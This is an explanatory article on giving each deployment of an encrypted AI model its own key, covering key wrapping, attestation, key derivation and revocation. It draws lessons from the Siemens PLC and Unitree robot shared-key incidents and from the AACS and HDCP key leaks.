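# Separate keys for each deployment of an AI model: how they limit the damage from a stolen key

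## What a model key protects, and what a stolen key opens

A model key is the secret a company uses to encrypt an AI model before putting it on machines that other people own. A company that sells its model this way to phone makers, hospitals or banks can use the same key for every installed copy, or give each deployment (one installed copy, on one device or at one customer) its own key. Separate keys take more work to make and track, but they are meant to limit the damage if someone steals one. How much they limit it depends on which key the thief took and whether the thief also got the model.

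### Why companies ship weights at all

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Each unit of a neural network multiplies its inputs, a_1 to a_n, by weights, sums the results and adds another learned number, b, to compute w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + ... + w_na_n + b. *Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019) uses a small image classifier for its measurements, with weights that fill a file of 191,124 bytes. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion learned numbers. Anyone who has these numbers unencrypted and knows how the units connect can run the model on any sufficiently powerful hardware without the owner's permission.

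The weights would be safer if the model owner, meaning the company that trained the model, kept them on its own servers and answered questions over the network, but many customers don't want that. NVIDIA, the chip maker, describes businesses that want to process their data inside environments they control, and to pay a predictable price instead of a metered one. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* adds latency, sovereignty and the need to work without a connection. So the model owner places copies on hardware that someone else can physically open. VanNostrand and colleagues assumed that a hostile user controls the device's operating system, memory and storage, and will succeed in leaking any part of the model left there unencrypted.

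### Encryption, wrapping and the check before release

The first defence is encryption at rest. The owner encrypts the file of weights with the model key, so a thief who copies the disk cannot read them without that key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that methods for computing directly on encrypted data are still too slow for AI models, so every working deployment has to decrypt its weights somewhere. Microsoft separates theft at rest, of stored files and keys, from theft at runtime, when an attacker has taken over a process that holds the decrypted material. The usual protection at runtime is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware whose memory the machine's operating system cannot read. If a flaw in that environment exposes the decrypted weights, encryption at rest does not protect them.

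Encrypting a very large file separately for every customer takes time and storage. Most designs avoid this by key wrapping, which means encrypting one key with another. The owner encrypts the weights once with a model key, then encrypts that short key separately for each recipient. In *Tessera* (2026), a design for AI chips in edge devices, the manufacturer gives each chip a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that chip, and a private key, which is fused into the silicon and decrypts those messages. The developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit model key, then wraps the model key with the chip's public key so that no other device can decrypt it.

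The model key inside the wrapping is the same on every device, though, so a thief who unwraps it on one chip can decrypt the file on all of them. The owner can prevent this by encrypting the weights under a different model key for each deployment. A stolen model key then opens only one file, but that file contains the same weights as all the others.

The private key in such a chip is an identity key, which belongs to that chip alone and lets it prove which chip it is. The chip also uses the key for attestation, which means signing a report of what hardware and software a machine is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues write in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet engineers' description of the method, that its purpose is to let one end of a connection know whether the other is in an intended operating state.

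A model owner can make the release of the model key depend on that report. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the customer starts a protected virtual machine from an image built by the model provider. A verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, which stops an attacker from recording one good answer and replaying it later. The machine gathers evidence about its processor, graphics chip and software, binds the evidence to that number and returns it. The verifier then compares the evidence with a list of approved values. A key broker, the service that holds the model key, checks the requester's identity and the verifier's result. If both pass, it sends the key into the protected memory over a secure channel.

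Owners also need to retire keys. Rotation means replacing a key with a new one, on a schedule or after a theft, and revocation means telling the rest of the system to stop accepting a key. In *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Barker and Barker (2025) suggest a lifetime of about a year for a key used to derive others, and as little as a day or a week for one that wraps very many keys in a short time. They describe these figures as rough, and base them less on the strength of the ciphers than on the chance that somebody gets physical or logical access to the key. Even after rotation or revocation, a stolen key still decrypts whatever the owner had already encrypted with it, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attackers who copy encrypted weights now and wait for a way to decrypt them.

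A lease is permission to use the model that lapses unless the owner renews it. Microsoft recommends treating every key release as a lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. It also notes that disconnected devices cannot rely on live revocation, so their owners have to choose between a lease long enough to cover time offline and a shorter one that may lapse and stop the device in the field. A lease constrains only a machine that still enforces it, so an attacker who has already copied the decrypted weights can keep using them after the lease lapses.

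### How to make a thousand different keys

In 2019, VanNostrand and colleagues proposed that providers encrypt models with a different secret key for each pair of device and model, so that the disclosure of one key would not compromise every model on every device. For cloud systems, Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly advise against using the same key to protect too many copies of a model.

The simplest way to make per-deployment keys is to draw each one at random, so that stealing one doesn't help a thief find the others. But the owner has to store all the keys to encrypt anything for the devices later, and anyone who steals that list gets every key. Key pairs like those in *Tessera* ease this problem because the owner needs to keep only the public halves. This helps only if the manufacturer keeps no copies of the private halves, and *Tessera* allows the manufacturer to generate those keys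 and inject them into the chips.

The alternative is to compute the keys. The owner keeps a single master key and applies a key-derivation function, or KDF, to it and to each device's identifier:

K_i = KDF(K_master, ID_i)

The standard account is by Chen (2022), in *Recommendation for Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions*, also from NIST. At the core of each KDF she specifies is a pseudorandom function, or PRF: a calculation whose results look random to anyone who lacks the key, in the sense that no feasible test can tell them apart from random strings. One common form, when a single pass gives enough bits, is

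K_i = PRF(K_master, 1 ‖ Label ‖ 0 ‖ Context ‖ L)

where ‖ means "followed by". The 1 is a counter, Label names the purpose of the key, the 0 is a separator, Context carries the device's identifier, and L is the length of the key in bits. The factory computes the result for each serial number and writes it into that device. The owner can throw the results away, since the same master key and serial number will produce the same K_i ten years later.

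Suppose a thief extracts K_i from device i, knows both serial numbers, and wants K_j. If K_i and the serial numbers helped predict K_j, the thief could use them to tell the function's results from random strings, which a sound PRF prevents. Chen calls this property key separation and requires that the compromise of some derived keys not weaken any of the others. The thief can also try to recover the master key by testing every possible one until it yields K_i, which takes up to 2^w attempts for a master key of w bits. This is infeasible for 256 bits, but 40 bits takes only about a trillion attempts, which modern hardware can complete in an afternoon. If the master key is that short, a thief with one stolen device can recover it and derive the other devices' keys.

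Careless encoding can also give two devices the same key, as when a factory writes both batch 1, device 23 and batch 12, device 3 as "123". Chen therefore requires an encoding in which different inputs always give different strings.

A thief who has K_master needs only a device's serial number, which manufacturers often print on the case, to compute its key. This works for every device made so far and for those the factory has not yet built.

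An owner can limit this by deriving keys in layers. In Chen's three-level example, one top key yields three middle keys, and each middle key yields two bottom keys. If each middle key goes to a different factory and the top key stays in a vault, a burglar who steals one factory's key can compute the two keys below it but no others, because keys can only be derived downwards.

The damage from a break-in therefore depends on which layer of key a device carries. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a distributor that burns a key-derivation key into a device's protected fuses instead of the model keys, partly so that it can change the cryptography later even though the fuses are permanent. A break-in exposes only one device if each has a different key-derivation key, but if the distributor burns the same one into all of them, every customer has the master key on site.

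### Four kinds of theft

"A stolen key" can mean several things, and the owner's options differ a good deal between them.

The mildest case is the theft of one deployment's key. The thief can decrypt the model stored for that deployment and any later updates encrypted with the same key. To withdraw the key, the owner stops sending anything encrypted with it and, where the device allows, installs a new one. If each deployment has its own key, this does not affect other customers. But the owner must first discover the theft. Barker and Barker call undetected compromise the worst form, and here it means that the owner will keep sending new versions of the model that the thief can decrypt.

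A stolen master key opens every deployment whose key derives from it. To withdraw it, the owner has to choose a new master key and replace the key in each device. Barker and Barker count this among the cases where the costs of changing keys are "painfully high", and it may be impossible where the old key is stored in fuses. An attacker can sometimes get the same result without seeing any key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a case in which the owner keeps the keys in a cloud provider's key service and an attacker takes over the owner's administrator account. The attacker can then make the service decrypt the weights with one edit to the access policy.

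In a system with a key broker, a thief who steals a chip's identity key can sign false attestations, so that a machine under the thief's control passes for the approved chip and the broker releases the model key to it. The identity key alone doesn't decrypt the model. The thief can repeat the attack for each new model until the identity key is revoked and every verifier has received the revocation. In a design like *Tessera*, where the identity key also unwraps the model key, stealing the identity key amounts to stealing the deployment's key as well. The manufacturer vouches for its chips with a signing key, and a thief who stole that key could vouch for chips that don't exist.

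The fourth kind of theft is of the decrypted weights. The thief no longer needs a key, so rotating or revoking keys doesn't help. Researchers have tried two ways to keep some control over stolen weights. One is a lock, which changes the weights so that the model is useless without a secret, although this is not encryption. The other is a customer mark, a hidden difference that identifies whose copy leaked but does not stop anyone from running the model.

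The first three thefts often lead to the fourth, but not always. A thief may have a deployment's key but no copy of the encrypted file, or the owner may revoke a stolen identity key before the broker releases anything. An attacker can also get the weights without stealing a key, by reading the protected memory while the model runs.

### A thousand deployments

A small calculation shows what separate keys save. Take 1,000 deployments, and suppose that each has a 0.1% chance per year of losing its key to a thief, independently of the rest. Each deployment gets through the year safely with probability 0.999, so all of them do with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one theft is

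1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

and this holds whether the keys are the same or different. What differs is how many deployments the thief can then open.

| | One shared key | 1,000 separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one theft in a year | 63% | 63% |
| Chance that thieves can open every deployment within a year | 63% | practically zero |
| Average number they can open after one year | 632 | 1 |
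| Chance that thieves can open every deployment within ten years | over 99.99% | practically zero |
| Average number they can open after ten years | nearly 1,000 | about 10 |

The ten-year rows assume that the owner never rotates a key. The chance of four or more thefts in the same year is about 2%, so even in a bad year an owner with separate keys has only a handful of customers to deal with. An owner with a shared key has to reach all 1,000 customers after a theft before sending out anything new.

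If every key theft also yields the decrypted weights, separate keys do not reduce the chance that the weights leak. All 1,000 copies hold the same weights, so a thief needs only one. The chance of a leak somewhere is 63% a year whether the deployments share a key or have separate ones.

If the protected hardware holds or the thief never finds the encrypted file in nine of ten key thefts, the chance of losing the weights falls to 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5% a year. Shipping 100 copies instead of 1,000 has the same effect. To bring the risk down to 1% a year with all 1,000 copies deployed, the owner would have to reduce the chance of losing the weights at each deployment to about one in 100,000.

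The 0.1% is an invented figure, and the comparison depends even more on the assumption that thefts are independent. Real deployments are grouped in data centres. Suppose the same 1,000 are split evenly among ten data centres, and each data centre has a 0.1% chance a year of being entered by a thief who takes all the keys there. The chance of any theft drops to about 1% a year. The average number of deployments open to thieves is still one with separate keys, but it is now about ten with a shared key, so separate keys are better by a factor of about ten instead of 632.

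A flaw common to all the devices is worse for the owner. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that somebody finds a way to extract every device's key over the network. The average with separate keys then rises from one deployment a year to about eleven, and ten of those come from the common flaw. The flaw adds more to the average than all the individual thefts combined once its chance passes 0.1% a year. If the flaw requires an attacker to have the device in hand, separate keys regain much of their value, because the attacker must get hold of each device whose key they want, although one device is still enough to get the weights.

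## One key for a whole product line: Siemens controllers and Unitree robots

Siemens, the German industrial group, gave every controller in a product family the same private key, and Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, built one encryption key into several robot models. In both cases, security researchers obtained the key and contacted the manufacturer before publishing anything.

### The Siemens controllers

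A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and controls motors, pumps and valves. Factories, food plants and chemical plants around the world use two Siemens PLC families, the S7-1200 and the S7-1500. Engineers write the program on an ordinary computer with Siemens' TIA Portal software and load it into the controller. Operators supervise the machine from a panel.

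In early 2013 Siemens introduced a new encryption design for both families and chose fixed keys. Siemens later explained that there was no practical way to distribute separate keys for industrial systems at the time, and that it could not justify the extra work for customers.

In October 2022, researchers at the security firm Claroty announced in *The Race to Native Code Execution in PLCs* that they had extracted a private key from the protected memory of a Siemens controller and found that every controller in the product line shared it. Some of the encryption used a key specific to one model, but every unit of that model had the same key. The private key was not in the firmware files that Siemens distributes, so the researchers needed a real controller and a flaw that let them read its memory, but they needed only one controller. The public register of security flaws lists the weakness as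 CVE-2022-38465, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

The key protected the confidential part of each project, which holds passwords and further cryptographic keys. It also protected the traffic between a controller and the computers and panels connected to it. Someone with the key could recover the passwords from a copy of the project or from the controller's memory card. Siemens offers four levels of password protection, from open access to no communication without a password, and Claroty found that anyone with the key could bypass all of them. An intruder on the plant's network who had the key could also pose as the controller, take over an engineer's session and change the program, or listen to the traffic and decrypt it.

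All of this required access to the plant's network or files, so the key was of little use against a well-isolated controller. Siemens knew of no attacks that had used the key, but considered them increasingly likely.

Siemens responded by abandoning the shared key. Starting with version 17 of TIA Portal, each device has its own password to protect its configuration data, and TLS 1.3, a standard protocol that also secures websites, protects the connections. Someone who has the old key can no longer use it to attack a controller that uses both protections.

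In the advisory *SSA-568427* (2022), Siemens told owners to install new firmware, convert each project to the matching version, load it back into the controller and set the controller to accept only secure connections. New firmware alone was not enough, because an unconverted project still relied on the old protection. Siemens planned no fix for one PC-based controller. It advised owners who could not update to use the old connections only on trusted networks and to protect their project files and memory cards.

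Many owners seem to have kept the old protocol. Finck and Dohrmann (2023), in *A Decade After Stuxnet*, wrote that it was still the most widespread and that the new one had hardly reached existing machines. They expected the old protocol to stay in use for decades, because machines last a long time, updates cost money and many installations cannot be updated.

Separate keys also created the problem of getting the right key into each controller safely. *Nope S7ill Not Secure* (2024) describes an attack on the newest Siemens version that steals a controller's private key while the controller is first receiving it. The flaw is serious, but the thief gets only the key of the controller under attack, whereas Claroty's researchers got the key of a whole family.

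### The Unitree robots

Unitree's robots use Bluetooth for initial setup, so that an owner can connect them to Wi-Fi from a phone. The robots accept only encrypted setup messages, but every robot used the same encryption key. Andreas Makris, one of the researchers who found the problem, published the key on X in July 2025. On 20 September he and his colleagues released the full disclosure under the name UniPwn. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the affected models as the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a disclosure by the security research group AHA!, every robot of those models with current firmware had the flaw.

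Anyone with the key could pass as an authorised user of any such robot within Bluetooth range. A second flaw, in how the robot handled its Wi-Fi settings, then gave that person complete control. A hijacked robot could find other Unitree robots nearby and take them over in the same way, without anyone directing it. If each robot had its own key, the second flaw would still have existed, but a hijacked robot would not have held the keys to others.

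Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could implant a program that copies data from the robot and stops the owner from installing new firmware. Infected robots then couldn't receive the maker's fix. Makris was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2.

The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. By AHA!'s account, Unitree indicated on 20 July that a fix might take years. It stopped answering the researchers that month, and they decided to publish. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. AHA! checked on 7 October and found that recent updates did not address the flaw. In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to switch off Bluetooth and connect their robots only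 to isolated Wi-Fi networks.

Unitree had lost control of a key before. After researchers reported a backdoor in its older Go1 robot, the company told Axios that hackers had illegally obtained the management key of an outside cloud service and used it to change data and programs on customers' robots (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025). Unitree said newer models were not affected.

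By 2026 the G1 seems to have had a separate key for each robot, but Unitree's cloud service gave the keys to people who didn't own the robots. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme could get the key of any G1 within Bluetooth range. The service checked that the person asking had a Unitree account, which is free, but not that they owned the robot. Checking who is entitled to a key is the job of a key broker, and separate keys do little good if the broker gives them to anyone who asks.

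Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, about two months after the report. It made the change on its own servers, which protected all the robots at once. The flaws in the robots' own software took longer. When Laflamme published in late August, The Hacker News could not find a firmware release confirmed to fix them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

### Devices, cost and time

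Neither Siemens nor Claroty published a count of the controllers that shared the key. Finck and Dohrmann put Siemens' share of the world controller market at about 31%. That share covers all its product lines, but it suggests that a very large number of controllers shared the key. The only figure for the robots is a rough one, "thousands", from the headline of an entry in the OECD's AI incident database, *Unitree Robot Bluetooth Flaw Exposes Thousands to Remote Takeover* (2025). An AI system wrote the summary below the headline.

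| | Siemens S7 | Unitree UniPwn |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers obtained | The private key of a controller family | The Bluetooth key in every robot of four models |
| What it opened | Passwords, settings and traffic of any controller in the family, given access to its network or files | Together with a second flaw, full control of any robot in Bluetooth range |
| How to withdraw it | New firmware and a converted project on each controller | New firmware on each robot |
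| How long that took | A fix was ready at disclosure; many controllers may never get it | No fix nearly five months after the first report |

Neither company published what the repair cost, but the work per device differs considerably. A robot's owner has to install an update, once there is one. A plant with 200 controllers has to update and reload all 200, each at a time when its machine can do without the controller. Siemens produced a fix much faster than Unitree, yet it may take longer to get rid of its old key, so the time a maker needs to write new software is a poor guide to how long a stolen key stays useful.

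The risk also depended on who knew the key. Claroty kept the Siemens key to itself and published its research after a fix was available, so owners had some time to update before a criminal could extract it too. Makris published the Unitree key while every robot still accepted it. Publishing a shared key once exposes every device that uses it, even to attackers who couldn't have extracted the key themselves.

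### What carries over to AI models

Neither incident was a theft of model weights. The Siemens key protected passwords, settings and traffic, and the Unitree key protected a setup channel. An attacker with full control of a robot also controls the AI models stored on it, and Laflamme listed replacing the G1's image-recognition model as one possible attack. But that would be tampering with a model on a customer's robot, and the researchers did not report copying any weights.

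A company that encrypts its model with one key for all customers has made the choice Siemens made in 2013, and is open to the attack Claroty used to get the Siemens key. A thief can buy a single device and work on it in private for as long as necessary. Keeping the key out of downloadable files, as Siemens did, makes it harder to extract but doesn't limit what it opens.

After the theft, though, each additional controller or robot gives an attacker another machine to control, so separate keys would have prevented most of the potential harm in both incidents. Separate keys prevent less harm when every device holds the same weights, but they still protect whatever differs between customers, such as a version of the model the owner has trained further on one hospital's records.

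Replacing a stolen key would be about as slow for a model as it was for the controllers, and some devices would not get the new key. The model's owner would then have to either stop sending those customers new versions or keep sending them files that the thief can open.

### Rules against shared secrets

ETSI, a European standards body, has rules against this kind of key in EN 303 645, its standard for connected consumer products. Provision 5.4-3, in the copy published by the documentation project StrictDoc, reads: "Hard-coded critical security parameters in device software source code shall not be used." Critical security parameters are secrets such as private keys and passwords.

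Taken literally, that sentence would still let a factory load the same key into every device, as long as the key was not in the source code. Provision 5.4-4 partly addresses this by requiring a separate secret for each device if the secret is used to check software updates or to protect communication with the product's associated services. A phone app can count as an associated service, so the provision seems meant to prevent shared Bluetooth keys like Unitree's. A key that only decrypts a model already stored on the device does not clearly fall under either use.

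The 2024 edition of ETSI's standard, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*, also excludes devices made primarily for manufacturing, healthcare or other industrial uses. It therefore does not cover the Siemens controllers, which will come under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead, and would not cover an AI model on a hospital's equipment. ETSI did not design the requirements to withstand sophisticated attacks or sustained physical access, which a thief with a device on a workbench would have. The standard is also voluntary, as the German cybersecurity agency notes in *Consumer IoT*.

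The UK has turned parts of the standard into law. Since 29 April 2024, *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) have required that passwords on connectable products be "unique per product" or "defined by the user of the product". A maker may compute a password from a serial number only with an accepted encryption or keyed hashing method, which is the same idea as deriving each device's key from a master key. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws, say when they will reply, and state how long they will provide security updates, though the regulations set no minimum period.

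Under the UK's password rule, however, passwords "do not include" cryptographic keys. A manufacturer can comply by meeting ETSI's provisions on passwords, and the regulations don't use ETSI's provisions on keys. A company could therefore give every customer's device a different password, encrypt the AI model on all of them with one key, and still comply with the rule.

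## Film discs and video cables: a different set of keys for each player

Film studios faced the model owner's problem before AI companies did, because they sell the same film to millions of people who play it on machines the studios don't control. *Next-Gen DVD Encryption*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), explains that many DVD players shared each device identity, so blocking a stolen identity would have disabled every player that used it.

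Two later systems could give each device its own keys. AACS (Advanced Access Content System) encrypts films on Blu-ray and HD DVD discs. HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection) encrypts the picture on the cable between a player and a screen. Attackers beat AACS by reading keys out of player software. HDCP had a worse flaw, because anyone with the keys of about 40 devices could calculate every other device's keys.

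### How a disc excludes a player

Nobody can change a disc after it is pressed, and many players never go online, so the licensing body, AACS LA, revokes a stolen key through the discs released afterwards. Under its specification, *Advanced Access Content System* (2012), each disc carries a header from which every player except the revoked ones can compute the same media key. The media key unlocks a title key, which decrypts the film and so corresponds to a model key.

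The simplest header would contain a copy of the media key for every permitted player, encrypted with that player's own key. At 16 bytes per copy, a million players would take up 16 megabytes. AACS gives each player a 31-bit number, which allows for about two billion players, and a full list would take up 34 gigabytes. The factory would also have to include players not yet built, since a disc pressed today should play on next year's machines.

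AACS avoids the list through broadcast encryption, which encrypts one message for a large audience so that only chosen members can read it. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech described the version AACS uses, the subset-difference method, in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2001).

The method arranges the players as the leaves of a binary tree. With eight players, the top of the tree splits into players 1–4 and 5–8, each half splits into two pairs, and each pair splits into single players. The authority encrypts the media key for groups that each contain all the players below one point in the tree except those below a second, lower point. Each group has its own key, which only its members can compute.

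To exclude player 3, the authority needs one entry, for the group "1–8 except 3". To exclude players 1 and 3, it needs three: "1–2 except 1", "3–4 except 3" and "1–8 except 1–4". Together, these entries reach players 2, 4, and 5 to 8.

Excluding r players takes at most 2r − 1 entries, no matter how many players exist. The paths from the top of the tree to the excluded players fork at r − 1 points. Each unbranched stretch of path ends at either a fork or an excluded player, so there are at most (r − 1) + r stretches, and each needs at most one entry.

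Giving each player the right keys is harder. In a tree of 2^20 players, each player belongs to about four million groups, far too many to store a key for each. Naor and colleagues let the player compute the keys instead. The authority draws a random label for every branching point in the tree. A one-way function turns a label into a label for the left branch, a label for the right branch, and a key. To find the key for a group, the authority starts with the label of the upper point, applies the function down to the lower point, and takes the key produced there.

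Each player receives the labels that hang just off its own path. Player 3's path from the top runs through 1–4 and 3–4, so for groups that start at the top it receives the labels for 5–8, 1–2 and 4. It can compute every label below those points, but none on its own path, and an entry that excludes player 3 always uses a key from that path. Player 3 also receives two labels for groups that start at 1–4 and one for groups that start at 3–4. One more key covers discs that exclude nobody, which makes 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For N players, with logarithms to base 2, each player stores

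½ log²N + ½ log N + 1

keys. If there are 2^20 players (about a million) and the authority excludes eight, log N is 20, so each player stores 200 + 10 + 1 = 211 keys and the header has at most 2 × 8 − 1 = 15 entries. The table compares this with a plain list and with the complete-subtree method, a simpler design from the same paper that gives each point in the tree an independent random key.

| Method | Header entries to exclude 8 of 2^20 players | Keys stored in each player |
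|---|---|---|
| One entry per permitted player | 1,048,568 | 1 |
| Complete subtree | at most 136 | 21 |
| Subset difference | at most 15 | 211 |

The 211 keys take up about 3.4 kilobytes, and the encrypted keys in the header take up 240 bytes. In simulations by Naor and colleagues, the average header was shorter, with each excluded player adding about 1.25 entries. They estimated that a 3-megabyte header on a DVD Audio disc could exclude up to 250,000 devices, compared with about 10,000 under the method then in use.

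The owners of all the excluded players also gain nothing by pooling their keys. Naor and colleagues require each group's key to look random even to someone who holds all the secrets of every player outside the group. Players in this scheme share many labels, so their sets of keys overlap. This does no harm as long as the keys a thief has don't help him compute the ones he lacks.

### The leaks of 2007

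The people who broke AACS left this mathematics alone. They ran player software on ordinary PCs and searched it for keys.

Attackers started in late 2006 with title keys. Slashdot's *AACS Device Key Found* (2007) credits the method to muslix64, a member of the Doom9 web forum. A title key opens only one film, so somebody had to get each new disc, extract its key and post it online.

On 11 February 2007 another member, Arnezami, obtained a processing key, the AACS term for the key of one group of players. Princeton CITP reported that the key apparently opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale. According to a post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series (2007), all the discs seemed to carry entries for the same 512 groups. AACS LA could have used different groups on different discs, and Arnezami would then have needed many keys.

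By 24 February a third member had found a device key, the AACS name for one of the labels stored in a player. A player's device keys are more useful to a thief because they also yield the processing keys for new discs until AACS LA revokes the player.

AACS LA could not revoke the player quickly, because its specification lets manufacturers either give each player its own keys or use one set in many players. According to CDRinfo, AACS LA chairman Michael Ayers said that each hardware player had its own set, which the organisation could revoke without affecting any other player. But the leaked keys came from PC software, where every copy of a program used the same set. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that revoking them would affect everyone who used WinDVD or PowerDVD.

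The software makers therefore had to get new keys to their customers first. They also had to restructure the programs so that attackers couldn't find the new keys by repeating the same analysis. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) attributes much of the delay to this work. The updates came out in early April. Corel, the publisher of WinDVD, told customers they would no longer be able to play high-definition discs unless they installed the free patch, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007).

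The licence agreement also gave manufacturers 90 days' notice before a revocation. The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May, 100 days after Arnezami's discovery. On 17 May, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying program to open them. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reported that SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked the others. AACS LA could identify and revoke that key too, but only after another 90 days. HITB's *Latest AACS Processing Key released* (2007) reported that a processing key for the new discs was also public by 31 May.

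Revocation did not protect discs already sold, because their headers still contained the entry that Arnezami's key opened, and nobody could rewrite those headers. Honest customers could therefore still play their old discs on revoked players. Nobody could take back the published key either. The Berkman Center's *Digg's Battle Over DMCA* records how users of the news site Digg joined forces to spread it.

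Revoking a stolen key can backfire. An earlier instalment of Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) describes a hypothetical thief who keeps a player's keys secret so that AACS LA won't revoke them, and releases only a few title keys each week. Once AACS LA revokes the player, the thief has no reason to keep its keys secret and can publish them, letting anyone decrypt every older disc. AACS LA may therefore do better to wait before revoking a stolen key.

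### HDCP: forty devices give away all the others

Intel's cable encryption, first published in *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000), gives each device a public key and a private key. The public key is a row of 20 ones and 20 zeros, and the private key is a list of 40 large numbers. When a player connects to a screen, the two exchange public keys. Each then adds up its private numbers at the positions where the other's public key has a one. Both get the same total, which they use as their shared secret.

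The totals match because the licensing authority computes every private key from one secret master table, 40 numbers wide and 40 high. A two-by-two table with small numbers shows how this works, and why it fails. Suppose the master table has the rows (3, 5) and (5, 2), and the player's public key is (1, 2). The authority multiplies the table by it to get the player's private key:

3×1 + 5×2 = 13 and 5×1 + 2×2 = 9

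A screen with the public key (2, 1) gets the private key (11, 12) in the same way. The player multiplies its private numbers by the screen's public ones and adds the results, which gives 13×2 + 9×1 = 35. The screen does the same with its own private numbers and the player's public ones, and gets 11×1 + 12×2 = 35.

Now suppose a thief extracts both private keys. The thief doesn't know the table, but can write its rows as (a, b) and (b, c), since the two corners must match. The first private number of each device gives

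a + 2b = 13 and 2a + b = 11

so a is 3 and b is 5. The player's second number gives b + 2c = 9, so c is 2. With the whole table, the thief can invent a device with the public key (1, 1) and compute its private key, (8, 7). When it connects to the genuine player, the player computes 13 + 9 = 22 and the fake computes 8×1 + 7×2 = 22, so the player accepts it.

*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that working out the real table takes 40 devices instead of two. Their public keys have to differ enough for the equations to have a single solution. In the paper's simulations, 40 random devices were enough about 30% of the time and 50 were enough 99.9% of the time. Devices give out their public keys freely, so an attacker can pick a suitable set before opening any of them. The calculation then takes seconds on a desktop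 computer. An attacker could also get keys without breaking into a device, because a licensed manufacturer could buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000.

HDCP has a revocation list too, but someone with the master table can compute new keys that aren't on it. A fake screen can also send the player's own public key back to it and compute the matching private key. The player doesn't check for this, and blocking that key would also block a genuine player.

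The designers chose this arithmetic to fit HDCP into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic switching elements of a chip. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a design with standard cryptography would need somewhat under 30,000 gates, and recommended abandoning HDCP. About five years later the studios were still relying on HDCP, and Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* found no sign that the warning had changed their plans.

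On 14 September 2010 news broke that someone had posted the master key online, and two days later Intel confirmed that it was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. Intel was still investigating how the person had obtained it. TechSpot reported that Intel told reporters the key could generate working device keys, but that it expected HDCP to remain effective because legal remedies existed against anyone who sold a circumvention device. Using the key also required custom hardware, which Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* gave as a reason to expect less immediate piracy than after DVD encryption was broken.

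| | AACS, 2007 | HDCP, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| What leaked | Title keys, a processing key and device keys from PC software | The master table behind every device's keys |
| What it opened | Every disc then on sale | The connection between any two devices that use those keys |
| How to withdraw it | New player software, then a new header on later discs | New keys from a new table in every device |
| How long that took | 100 days from the processing key's discovery to the first new discs | Intel kept the system and relied on the law |

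AACS and HDCP both compute the keys of many devices from a few secrets, just as a model owner can derive a key for each deployment from a master key. This is safe with a function like those Chen specifies, because stolen outputs don't help a thief find the others. HDCP's keys were all different, but each one revealed part of the master table. A model owner therefore has to consider what a thief could compute from 40 or 1,000 stolen keys, as well as from one.

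### From films to versions of a model

Most model owners don't need the subset-difference header. A plain list of wrapped keys for 1,000 deployments takes up at least 16 kilobytes, and even a list for a million is small compared with weights that fill many gigabytes. A new device can receive its own wrapped key when the owner installs it. Broadcast encryption becomes useful when the owner sends one small model to millions of devices that can't go online to get a key.

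Revocation has the same limit for models as for films. If the owner revokes a stolen key before releasing version 5, the thief can't use it to open version 5 but can still open any copy of version 4 made earlier. Unlike a film studio, the owner can replace the encrypted file on connected devices, which stops a thief who has the old key but hasn't yet copied the old file.

How much revenue this saves depends on how fast old versions lose their value. Another instalment of Princeton CITP's *AACS* models the contest for films. The value of protecting a film falls exponentially after its release, by about 63% in L days, and attackers break a new player every C days on average. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep a share of roughly

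C / (C + L)

of what perfect protection would earn them. The post guesses that C would be a matter of weeks and L a matter of months. With C at 30 days and L at 180, the studios keep 14%. If a model loses value twice as fast because better ones replace it, L is 90 and its owner keeps 25%. These inputs are only illustrations, but they suggest that making thefts rarer helps more than quick ageing does. If attackers needed a year for each theft, the same owner would keep 80%.

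AI models go out of date quickly, which also makes it easier to decide whether to revoke a key. If the thief responds by publishing the old versions, the model's owner loses less than a film studio would.

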